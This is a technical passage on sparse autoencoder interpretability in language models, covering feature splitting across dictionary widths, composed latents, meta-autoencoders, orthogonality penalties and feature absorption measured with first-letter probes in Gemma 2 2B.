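Examples of splits and missing concepts don't show how a wider dictionary uses its extra latents overall. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, devised a test for this. They trained eight dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two on the language model Pythia-410M. The test moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one:

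1. Take one latent from the larger dictionary and find the latent in the smaller dictionary whose direction is most similar.
2. Add the larger dictionary's latent to the smaller dictionary, without removing anything, and measure the reconstruction error again.
3. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the latent mostly repeats information already there.

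Repeating a latent's contribution raises the error because the contributions add up. Suppose an activation has length 1 and an existing latent reconstructs 0.9 of it, leaving a squared error of 0.01. A second latent that also adds 0.9 in the same direction brings the total to 1.8 and raises the squared error to 0.64.

The 768-latent and 1,536-latent dictionaries for GPT-2 each have a latent that fires on "with", and the directions of these two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Another latent in the larger dictionary fires on "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity is only 0.35. When the "make sure" latent is active, reconstruction error rises for both dictionaries, but about twice as much for the smaller one.

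Bussmann and Leask classed a latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary was 0.7 or less, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. The table gives the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents to the 768-latent dictionary.

| Latents from the larger dictionary | Error fell | Error rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
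| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By cosine similarity, 43% of the latents are novel, but 59% add information when judged by the change in error, because nearly a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error. The post's summary gives about 35% as novel and 65% as similar to latents in the smaller dictionary. The proportion therefore depends on the measure and the pair of dictionaries, and Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary.

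Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent dictionary's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference. Adding them also raises the number of active latents, which biases the comparison in their favor.

When Bussmann and Leask replaced latents in the smaller dictionary with closely related reconstruction latents from the larger one, most swaps slightly increased the error but reduced L0. So reconstruction latents mainly describe information the smaller dictionary already captured, using fewer active latents. They include near-copies, such as the "with" latent, as well as products of splitting, so their share of the larger dictionary doesn't measure how often latents split.

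The test can detect information that the smaller dictionary lacks, but it can't show whether a split is genuine, so the labels "novel" and "reconstruction" don't separate genuine features from artefacts. Suppose the model has features A and B from the earlier calculation, and the smaller dictionary covers both with one latent. Adding a perfect latent for A would raise the error on an A input from about 0.12 to 0.88, because the shared latent already supplies most of the same direction. The test would therefore classify the new latent as a reconstruction latent, even though A is a genuine finer feature.

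As a control, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. Differences between training runs therefore can't explain most of the novel latents in a wider dictionary. This agreement also makes it unlikely that the dictionaries are dividing featureless data at random.

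The team repeated the method on two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Latents in these dictionaries stopped reducing the error at a cosine similarity of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. Both kinds of latent appear in both models, but a threshold that works for one model won't necessarily work for the other.

### Families in astronomy abstracts

Similar directions can also suggest a split where there isn't one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* includes examples of both real and false splits. The researchers turned 272,000 abstracts of astrophysics papers into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and trained dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents on them. They matched each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar direction, and treated that match as a possible parent.

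The specific latents that appear around the general periodicity latent are related to it in meaning. One of them represents quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of very bright galactic nucleus) and appears only in the largest dictionary.

The same method produces a much stranger group around Luminous Blue Variables (LBV), a class of massive, unstable stars. Each dictionary has a latent for these stars. The largest also has two other latents whose nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionaries is the LBV latent. One represents Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi (LTB) models, which describe the universe, and the other represents Lyman Break Galaxies (LBG), which are distant galaxies. The three topics have little in common, and the researchers suggest that the group may reflect a superficial similarity between the acronyms. They conclude that the two extra latents are new rather than products of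 a split.

This method gives every new latent a parent, even if nothing in the smaller dictionary is related to it, because a nearest neighbour always exists. Another difficulty is that the embedding model may represent similarities in the acronyms' spelling. The group would then reflect a feature of the model, but not the astronomical one that its labels suggest.

The researchers also checked whether the family trees were consistent by matching latents in the smallest dictionary to those in the largest, first directly and then through the middle dictionary. If latents split cleanly, both routes should lead to the same descendants. Some latents recurred with perfect agreement, but for most of the others the overlap ranged from 0 to 0.6. The dictionaries differed in the number of active latents (16, 32 and 64) as well as in width, so width may not explain all of the disagreement.

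The paper uses "feature family" only for a general latent and several specific ones within a single dictionary. To find families, the researchers counted how often latents were active on the same abstracts and drew links from common latents to rarer ones. In the astronomy dictionaries, the general latent was active with its specific latents roughly 7 to 12 times as often as the specific latents were active with each other. For computer-science abstracts, the ratio was only about 1.2 to 3.5. The method selects latents that are active together, so it partly guarantees this pattern. Still, the families show that a general latent and more specific versions of it can exist in the same dictionary.

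### Width comparisons from 2025 and 2026

If splitting reveals a finite set of features, it should eventually stop. The eight GPT-2 dictionaries show no clear end to it. From 6,144 latents upwards, L0 stays at about 43 or 44, so these widths can be compared at nearly equal sparsity. The error still falls by about 6% in the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents. The earlier falls were larger, so the dictionaries may be approaching a limit, but gradually dividing continuous variation would also produce a smooth decline.

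In the small network that Bereska and colleagues studied, the feature count levelled off only when the sparsity penalty was strong enough. So if features keep splitting in a language model's dictionary, the cause could be the training settings, more features to find, or both.

Leask and colleagues also tested how well a single GPT-2 latent could predict known properties of a text, such as the language or the sentiment of an Amazon review. Across eight datasets, latents from wider dictionaries weren't consistently better predictors. This is compatible with genuine splitting, since a general property such as sentiment might split into several latents that each predict it less well. But it is evidence against assuming that the widest dictionary has the best latent for every purpose.

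*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) offers a newer comparison in a much larger model, Gemma 3 27B. It examines how changes in a text's script, wording, language and meaning affect latents. To check that their results didn't depend on dictionary size, the researchers replaced dictionaries of about 16,000 latents with ones of about 262,000, and the patterns across the model's layers were nearly identical. But many latents could have split without changing the overall pattern, and the researchers didn't trace individual latents from one dictionary to the other.

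### Whether the model uses what people can read

A latent can have a clear label without matching a feature. Activations for texts on the same topic tend to be similar, so a dictionary that merely groups similar activations will often produce groups that people can name.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the true directions either, because different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations. Shi and colleagues describe mathematical results that guarantee recovery of the true directions under extra assumptions. One result requires the researcher to choose a function's inputs and observe its outputs, and another assumes a particular statistical model of the activations. Other results show that, in the settings they cover, the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. Nobody has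 established that a language model's activations meet such conditions.

Bricken and colleagues' examples partly answer this objection because they include effects on the output. Their one-layer model has no further layers between the neurons and the prediction, so they could calculate from the weights which tokens each latent favours. The digit latent gives digits a low weight as the next token, which matches a real regularity in the text and would be unlikely to result from an arbitrary division of base64 tokens. This is good evidence that the model represents and uses the distinction between letters and digits.

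The evidence from larger models is less specific to splitting. When Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activity, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction affects the output, but not that the model needs eleven San Francisco features rather than different combinations of a few broader ones. To test that, researchers would have to change the related latents separately and compare the effects.

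However, a weak effect from one latent wouldn't prove that a split is an artefact, because several latents may share the direction that a single latent would have carried. If three latents each carry a third of it, a method that tests them one at a time will find only a third of the effect for each. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) offers this as a possible reason why a smaller share of latents passed its tests for a computational role in Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents, than in Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

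A latent can clearly affect the output without showing exactly which features the model has. The latent for "the" in machine-learning text predicts machine-learning nouns, so the model must represent something about the topic. But the model could have separate features for "the" and machine learning, and the latent could stand for both at once. Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2, where some latents in a larger dictionary closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. To investigate these combinations, they developed meta-autoencoders, which look for the parts of a latent's direction.

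## Combinations of features that sparsity rewards

A latent that stands for both "the" and machine learning would be an example of *composition*, in which one latent covers a frequent combination of separate features. Composed latents are easy to confuse with finer features because both are narrow and easy to name, but a finer feature exists in the network itself. Suppose features A and B have directions v_A and v_B. If the network has no separate feature for the pair, an input with both produces the activation v_A + v_B, which latents for A and B can reconstruct on their own. If the network does have a feature for the pair, with direction w, the activation is v_A + v_B + w, and a dictionary without a latent for w misses that component.

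### What a combined latent saves

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which A and B are each either on or off. A dictionary could have one latent for each feature, with both latents firing when both features are on. It could instead have three latents that never fire together, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the pair. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

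If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, the two-latent dictionary has an L0 of 0.20. The three-latent dictionary needs one latent fewer whenever A and B occur together, so its L0 is

L0 = p_A + p_B − p_AB

where p_AB is the share of inputs with both features. If the features are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs and L0 is 0.19. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, it is 0.15. The three-latent dictionary is always sparser, even when A and B only meet by chance, and its only cost is an extra latent.

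The number of latents needed to represent every combination grows quickly with the number of features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network with three colour features and three shape features. A small dictionary might learn those six, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use one latent per input instead of two. With ten colours and ten shapes, the basic features would need 20 latents and the combinations 100. Composition should therefore become more common as dictionaries widen, which would make it look like feature splitting.

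### Till's argument

Demian Till used this incentive in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find True Features* to explain the splitting that Bricken and colleagues had reported. His example has a network with three features and an autoencoder with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are much more common than feature 3, and they often occur together in roughly fixed proportions.

Ideally, each feature would get its own latent, but an L1 penalty is lower when a single latent represents two features that are active together. If features 1 and 2 are perpendicular and both have strength one, separate latents have a total activity of 2, while a single latent along their sum has an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by using its three latents for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair, which leaves no latent for feature 3.

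Whether training prefers this depends on how rare feature 3 is and how strong the penalty is. With the loss given earlier and a penalty of α = 0.1, combining features 1 and 2 pays only if the pair occurs about 16 times as often as feature 3. With α = 0.5, it needs to occur only about 2.4 times as often. (This assumes that feature 3 occurs by itself and that every latent takes its best activity.)

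Till argued that adding a fourth latent solves this problem only if features 1 and 2 always combine in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the autoencoder may use the new latent for another mixture of the same two features. A real network would have many common features and frequent combinations of them, so the autoencoder could keep leaving out rare features as the dictionary grew. A dictionary wide enough to include everything would still contain so many combinations that the basic features would be hard to find.

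Till then applied this to "the" in mathematical prose. Suppose the model has nearly perpendicular features for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for topics such as topology. A narrow dictionary would combine "the" with mathematics in general because that pair is common. A wider dictionary would have room to combine "the" with topology. The latents would become more specific and share a direction, as Bricken and colleagues observed, even though the model has no feature for "the" in topology.

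One commenter asked how the combined latent could stay off when only feature 1 is present, since feature 1 points partly along the sum. Another gave encoder weights that keep it off. If a and b are the strengths of the two features, the three latents compute a − b, b − a and a + b − 1, with negative results set to zero. When a and b are each either 0 or 1, exactly one latent fires whenever at least one feature is present. But when both features are at half strength, all three latents are zero and the reconstruction fails completely. Combined latents therefore work best in a one-layer encoder when feature strengths are steady.

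A different reply was that the incentive exists but may not do much harm. Too much splitting may be better than too little, because researchers can still trace a computation through features that the dictionary has split. This doesn't resolve Till's main worry, though, because researchers can't trace a rare feature that doesn't appear in any latent.

### A toy model with composed features

To test Till's argument, researchers built a toy model with two pairs of features, (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). One pair could stand for two colours and the other for two shapes. Every input contained exactly one feature from each pair, and all four combinations were equally common. In one version the two active features always had the same strength, while in another each had its own random strength between 0 and 1.

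The researchers trained a network like Elhage and colleagues' to compress the four features into two dimensions. The network put x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the two-dimensional activations, trying five learning rates and five penalty strengths.

Most of the learned latents pointed along the diagonals, halfway between an x feature and a y feature. In the equal-strength version, only one of the five autoencoders that the researchers examined closely learned any of the original features. With independent strengths, nearly all settings produced clean diagonals. Some runs learned the original features, but other runs with diagonal latents reached a lower loss, so better optimisation would not have recovered the original features.

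The autoencoder had learned four directions in two opposite pairs, as the network had, but rotated by 45 degrees. Commenters objected that it could not have determined which features the experimenters had in mind. Its only input is points in a plane, and a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes. One commenter considered the result a success.

The objection is right about the equal-strength data. Every activation lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the simplest description of the data, and "composed" is only the experimenters' name for them. The lead researcher agreed that the dataset's true features were not the ones the post had claimed.

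With independent strengths, the activations fill a square evenly and vary equally in every direction, but the L1 penalty still favors the diagonals over the original axes. Exact reconstruction has an average total activity of 1 along the original axes and about 0.94 along the diagonals, although both need two active latents for almost every input. The lead researcher still saw a possible failure here, because people use autoencoders to find a network's underlying features. In the same reply, the researcher conceded that autoencoders might be unable to recover the original choice of axes, and that two sets of paired features were probably not the best way to study composition.

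A third version is a fairer test because 75% of its inputs contain only one feature and so lie on an original axis. With four latents, the original features now have a clearly lower average activity than the diagonals, about 0.63 against 0.77. More autoencoders learned the original features, but many still did not, and neither learning rate nor penalty strength had a consistent effect. Some of these runs had probably settled on poor solutions. Till suspected the same of some earlier runs and suggested that such a small autoencoder might get stuck easily.

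### When a combination deserves its own latent

If sparsity always favours a combined latent, researchers need another criterion for when to include one. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the latents' activities. A latent that is on for a share p of inputs takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input on average. For two separate latents, the description length is H(p_A) + H(p_B). For three latents that never fire together, it is H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB). The table applies these formulas to features that each occur on 10% of inputs.

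| A and B together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

L0 is lower with three latents than with two in every row. Description length is lower with two latents when the features are independent and with three when they often occur together. The change happens when A and B occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, where their correlation is only about 0.16.

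For rare features, a combined latent saves about p_AB log₂(1/(p_A p_B)) bits on the two original latents and uses about p_AB log₂(e/p_AB) bits itself. The two are equal when p_AB = e · p_A · p_B, so a combination should get its own latent once it occurs about 2.7 times as often as it would by chance. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens both in machine-learning text and everywhere else, the combination "the" in machine-learning text occurs exactly as often as it would by chance, so by this rule it should not have its own latent.

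The rule also penalises extremely wide dictionaries. As a rough upper limit, Ayonrinde and colleagues count L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token, where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits for each latent's strength. The GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents needs about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the activations directly. They report 13,993 bits for a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but that figure multiplies B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the GPT-2 autoencoder needs.

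Minimising description length doesn't always recover the basic features, though. In the example with three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally common. Six separate latents take about 5.5 bits per input and nine combined latents take about 4.5, so the rule selects the combinations even though colour and shape are independent. Coding each latent separately wastes bits because it doesn't use the fact that a red object can't also be blue. A compact description of the data may not match how the network organises its features.

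### Taking GPT-2's latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's latents are composed by looking for parts that the latents' directions share. They used a *meta-autoencoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. If "blue square" and "blue circle" are composed latents, both directions contain the direction for blue, and a small meta-dictionary can save space by learning blue once.

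The team applied this to a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-dictionary had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each original latent. A latent that fires on references to Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

To test whether these breakdowns were informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 entries, and replacing them with their closest matches from ordinary dictionaries made reconstruction only slightly worse. The wide dictionary's latents are therefore roughly sums of directions that a narrow dictionary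 already contains, as expected from Till's argument.

The meta-latents explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. The rest could be noise, further components that a small meta-dictionary can't fit, or a direction specific to Einstein. In the last case, the model would have an Einstein feature as well as the general ones.

A latent for the word "talk" shows how composition and splitting can coincide. It is a single latent in a dictionary of 24,576 entries and splits into seven in the next larger one. The original has only one active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. Several of the seven combine that meta-latent with another, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for commands at the start of a sentence. But this meta-autoencoder was trained on eight dictionaries of different sizes at once. The general "talk" direction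 probably appeared in several of them, which made the meta-autoencoder more likely to learn a meta-latent for it, as the researchers acknowledge.

Shared parts can also appear when the original latents match indivisible features. Suppose a network has seven related features, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 between any two. A single meta-latent along their average direction would explain about 83% of the variance in the seven directions, although none of the features is a combination. The recurrence of readable parts across otherwise unrelated latents is better evidence for composition. For example, the meta-latent for Germany also covers German names and places that have nothing to do with physics.

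The researchers also tested whether the parts affect GPT-2's predictions separately. When they replaced the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, GPT-2 placed Tokyo in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. When they swapped only some meta-latents, GPT-2's predictions for the language and currency changed, but it still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. This suggests that the city latents contain parts with different effects.

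The edit was imperfect, however. Before it, GPT-2 gave "Japan" over 300 times the probability of "France" as the completion of a sentence about Tokyo's country. Afterwards, the ratio was less than three. The researchers tried every combination of meta-latents from the two cities and reported the ones that worked. One successful edit moved Tokyo to France using a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", and there is no convincing explanation for why that worked. The experiment covered three cities, so it is only suggestive evidence that the model stores these attributes separately.

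Meta-latents are not necessarily the model's basic features either. A meta-dictionary as large as the original could copy it, and a smaller one can learn frequent combinations of parts for the same reason the original did. The team therefore claims only that some latents are more basic than others.

### Penalising similar latents

Till proposed a test that penalizes non-perpendicular decoder directions during the autoencoder's training. If the network's own features are close to perpendicular, the penalty should discourage combinations without making reconstruction much worse; otherwise, reconstruction should get much worse. Some commenters pointed out that the encoder weights for a combined latent can already be perpendicular, but the penalty applies to the decoder, where "blue square" is 45 degrees from both "blue" and "square".

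In the two-dimensional toy model, two versions of this penalty failed to recover the original features because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four original directions. A penalty based only on those angles therefore has the same value for both sets.

The penalty did have an effect in larger models. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) penalised each latent's highest cosine similarity to the others in a randomly chosen group. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and also tested the method on Llama 3 8B. In Gemma, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour fell to less than half its usual value, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. By Till's test, most of the similarity between neighbouring latents isn't needed to describe the activations.

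However, when Korznikov and colleagues measured composition with a meta-autoencoder, it had fallen by only 15%. Nearest-neighbour similarity is therefore a poor measure of composition. A latent can share components with many others without being very close to any of them. *C²R* (2026) reports that another training penalty reduced composition in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it measures composition only by nearest-neighbour similarity. The penalty could have produced the same result by pushing apart real features that the model stores close together.

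*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) targeted shared ingredients more directly by training a meta-autoencoder alongside the main one. Training penalized the main autoencoder whenever the meta-autoencoder could easily rebuild a latent's direction. In GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty increased both the error and the correlations. Levinson suggests that it forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data. Results in the larger Gemma 2 9B were less certain because those dictionaries had not finished training.

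If composition were the main cause of splitting, penalising it should leave fewer narrow latents. Levinson's examples show the opposite. In the ordinary dictionary, one latent for the word "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", while the penalised dictionary had a separate latent for each sense. The penalised dictionary also had three latents in place of a single ordinary one for "let". The new latents may well be more basic, because the two senses of "too" have little in common except spelling. But they are also narrower, so latents can become more specific when an autoencoder combines features less. The split didn't clearly improve interpretability scores either. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

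### How well the toy model predicted GPT-2

Till's argument and the two-dimensional experiment came before the meta-autoencoder results, and Leask and colleagues cite the experiment, along with other work, as having predicted the composition they found. The toy model correctly showed that training can reward latents for combinations of features, and that such latents can look perfectly clean. It poorly predicted how often this happens and what would prevent it, because the perpendicularity penalty had no effect in two dimensions but changed the dictionaries for Gemma and Llama.

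The choice of data largely determined the toy result. Almost every input in the first two versions contained a pair, so the autoencoder was trained almost entirely on combinations. When Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent autoencoder on four features that occurred independently, one on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, it recovered all four exactly. This result also follows from Till's argument, because the most common pair occurs on only 1.25% of inputs, and giving it a latent would leave none for a feature that occurs on 5%. Extra latents would remove this trade-off, but the autoencoder in this experiment had none.

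A language model's data is of both kinds, since some features almost always occur together and others co-occur only by chance. The share of composed latents should depend on the mix and on the dictionary's width. Recombination may have limits, since most latents in the embedding models mentioned earlier persisted as the dictionaries widened. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* adds that dictionaries trained on different data recovered shared features. Such stability would be surprising if sparsity kept combining features in new ways at every width. But a very frequent combination could also be stable, so a latent that persists isn't necessarily indivisible.

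The three-neuron digit network is less informative about composition than any of these toys. If its autoencoder may use only one latent per image, that latent has to represent everything about the image, such as "seven" together with "slanted". The autoencoder would have to combine the digit and the slant even if the network stored them along separate directions. Its latents therefore can't show whether a language model's autoencoder, with dozens of active latents per token, would combine features that the model stores separately.

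## General latents with gaps: absorption and hedging

A dictionary that combines two features in one latent usually needs three latents instead of two, because it still needs one for each feature by itself. It needs only two if one feature never occurs without the other. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" without "starts with S" would have nothing to represent. The dictionary can use that latent for the combination instead.

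In *feature absorption*, a general latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific latent carries its direction there. Plain splitting leaves no such gap, since the uppercase "L" latent and the lowercase "l" latent together cover the words that start with the letter. With absorption, a latent can seem to detect every word that starts with S but not fire on "short". A researcher who reads only the examples that activate it most strongly wouldn't notice.

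### Why a gap lowers the loss

In this example, the general feature (the parent) and the specific feature (the child) have perpendicular directions and a strength of one. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on another 5%. The dictionary has two latents.

If each latent matches one feature, the total activity is 1 on 20% of inputs and 2 on 5%, so the average L1 and L0 are both 0.30.

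Alternatively, the child's latent can point along the sum of the two features, while the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present. The child's latent then has an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The average L1 falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27, and L0 falls to 0.25. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

A one-layer encoder can produce this gap by subtraction. If p and c are the strengths of the parent and child, the parent's latent computes p − c, which is 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are. Its decoder direction remains correct, but its encoder has a negative component for the child. The child's latent has a correct encoder, but its decoder mixes the parent and child directions.

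Chanin and colleagues prove that partial versions of this arrangement also lower the penalty, so training can move towards absorption in small steps. Their proof doesn't fix the length of decoder directions, which lets L1 fall to 0.25. With directions of length one, L1 still falls at every step but stops at 0.27.

The gap comes from a reward for sparsity combined with a hierarchy of features. Dictionary size alone can't explain it, because both dictionaries in this example have two latents. Width still matters, because the "starts with S" direction can be absorbed into a latent for "short" only if the dictionary has one. Each additional word latent in a wider dictionary can create another gap.

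### The toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues tested this with their toy model, which has one common feature and three rare ones. The autoencoder had recovered all four features when they occurred independently. They then made one rare feature occur only alongside the common one, without changing the rare feature's overall frequency.

The common feature's latent now stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the two independent features stayed correct. In the original write-up, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the combined latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly the calculated √2.

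The gap was less complete when the parent's strength varied. A combined latent has a fixed direction, so it can't match every ratio of parent to child. The parent's latent made up some of the difference by firing weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1.0, at 0.12 when the parent was at 0.90, and not at all when the parent was at 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

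Which form to expect in a language model depends on whether parent and child strengths vary together. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a collection of synthetic tests, draws the child's strength independently of the parent's by default, which may be unrealistic, according to its documentation. A feature for a dog breed, for example, should probably be stronger when the "dog" feature is strong. The benchmark therefore has an option that scales the child's strength with the parent's. If the child's strength is otherwise steady, this fixes their ratio, and a single combined latent can represent both at any strength. More realistic data could therefore make complete gaps easier to produce.

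Absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. In another experiment, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's occurrences. With a weak penalty, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.61 instead of 1.00. When the penalty was quadrupled, it didn't fire at all in those cases. Absorption also appeared with ten features in nine dimensions, so the features don't have to be perpendicular.

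A TopK-style autoencoder has no sparsity penalty for absorption to reduce, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption there too. They used twelve features and allowed an average of two active latents per input. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten on 15%. An average input therefore contained 2.14 features, slightly more than the autoencoder could represent separately. Absorption reduces the number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. This suggests that absorption should help a TopK autoencoder much less once it is allowed enough active latents.

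### Spelling in Gemma 2 2B

The toy experiments explained gaps that the researchers had already found in Gemma Scope latents. The researchers suspected that hierarchies caused the gaps and built the toy model to check. The toy model therefore didn't predict that absorption occurs in language models. Comparing the two is more informative about the conditions that increase or reduce absorption.

The language-model study concerns the first letters of words, which are easy to label correctly. Each prompt to Gemma 2 2B gave two examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way. The researchers recorded the model's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, at the new word. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction in the activations for each letter. They used 80% of the words for training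 and the rest for testing.

For each letter, they then took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to that letter's probe. None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries matched the probes' performance. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In those with a high L0, they missed fewer words but often fired on the wrong ones.

One dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a "starts with S" latent with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The latent does not fire on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts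 with S" direction.

To check whether that contribution matters, the researchers zeroed individual latents and measured how much the model's preference for "S" over the other letters changed. Zeroing the "short" latent had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent beforehand, zeroing what remained of it had no significant effect. So in this example, the model's answer depends on the spelling component of the "short" latent.

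They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true first letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked with the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, but it succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain the failures, because switching off the general latent does nothing on words where it was already inactive. The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

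### Measuring splits and gaps

A missed word could also be a harmless result of plain splitting. If a researcher tests only the lowercase "l" latent, every word that starts with an uppercase "L" will look like a gap. Chanin and colleagues therefore first count the latents that share a letter, using a *k-sparse probe* (a classifier limited to k latents).

To choose the latents, they train a classifier on the whole dictionary with a penalty that favours using few inputs, and keep the k latents with the largest weights. They then train a new classifier on those k alone. If adding one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split. In one dictionary, a second latent for the letter L raises the score by about 0.08, and each later one adds less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent adds as much as 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would separate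 cases like these.

Once they have the letter's latents, they measure absorption in three steps:

1. They collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which all of the letter's latents are silent.
2. For each word, they estimate how much the model's answer would change if they deleted each active latent.
3. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0 on their measure of the model's preference.

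The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly. This measure is conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the direction. It also misses partial absorption, since it counts a word only if the letter's own latents do not activate at all.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a more inclusive absorption measure that can count partial absorption and several absorbing latents at once. It compares how much of the probe's direction comes from absorbing latents with how much comes from the main ones. If absorbing latents supply 0.6 and the main latents 0.3, the score for that word is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or two-thirds.

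The original metric doesn't work in Gemma 2 2B's later layers. After about layer 17, the model has already copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so deleting a latent at the word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues in those layers, but they can't confirm this with the metric. Measuring latents' contributions along the probe's direction would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't test whether those latents affect the model's behaviour.

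### Rates by width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including the ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* repeats the first-letter test on 36 other dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and allows a cleaner comparison. The table shows four of its TopK dictionaries. In the table, a narrower latent is any latent, other than the letter's main latents, for which at least half of the words it fires on start with the letter. The last column gives the number of letters whose first main latent fires on at least half of that letter's words.

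| Latents | L0 | Letter's words on which only a narrower latent fires | Chance that a main latent fires when a narrower one does | Letters covered by one main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 2% | 65% | 1.0 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 35% | 41% | 0.3 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 4% | 91% | 1.0 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 99% | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, the wider dictionary has far more gaps. At a fixed width of 65,000, raising L0 to 160 removes most of them. The toy model accounts for both results, since absorption can occur in more places when there are more word latents, and training favors it when few latents can be active. At an L0 of 640, the gaps disappear, but the latent is no longer specific to one letter.

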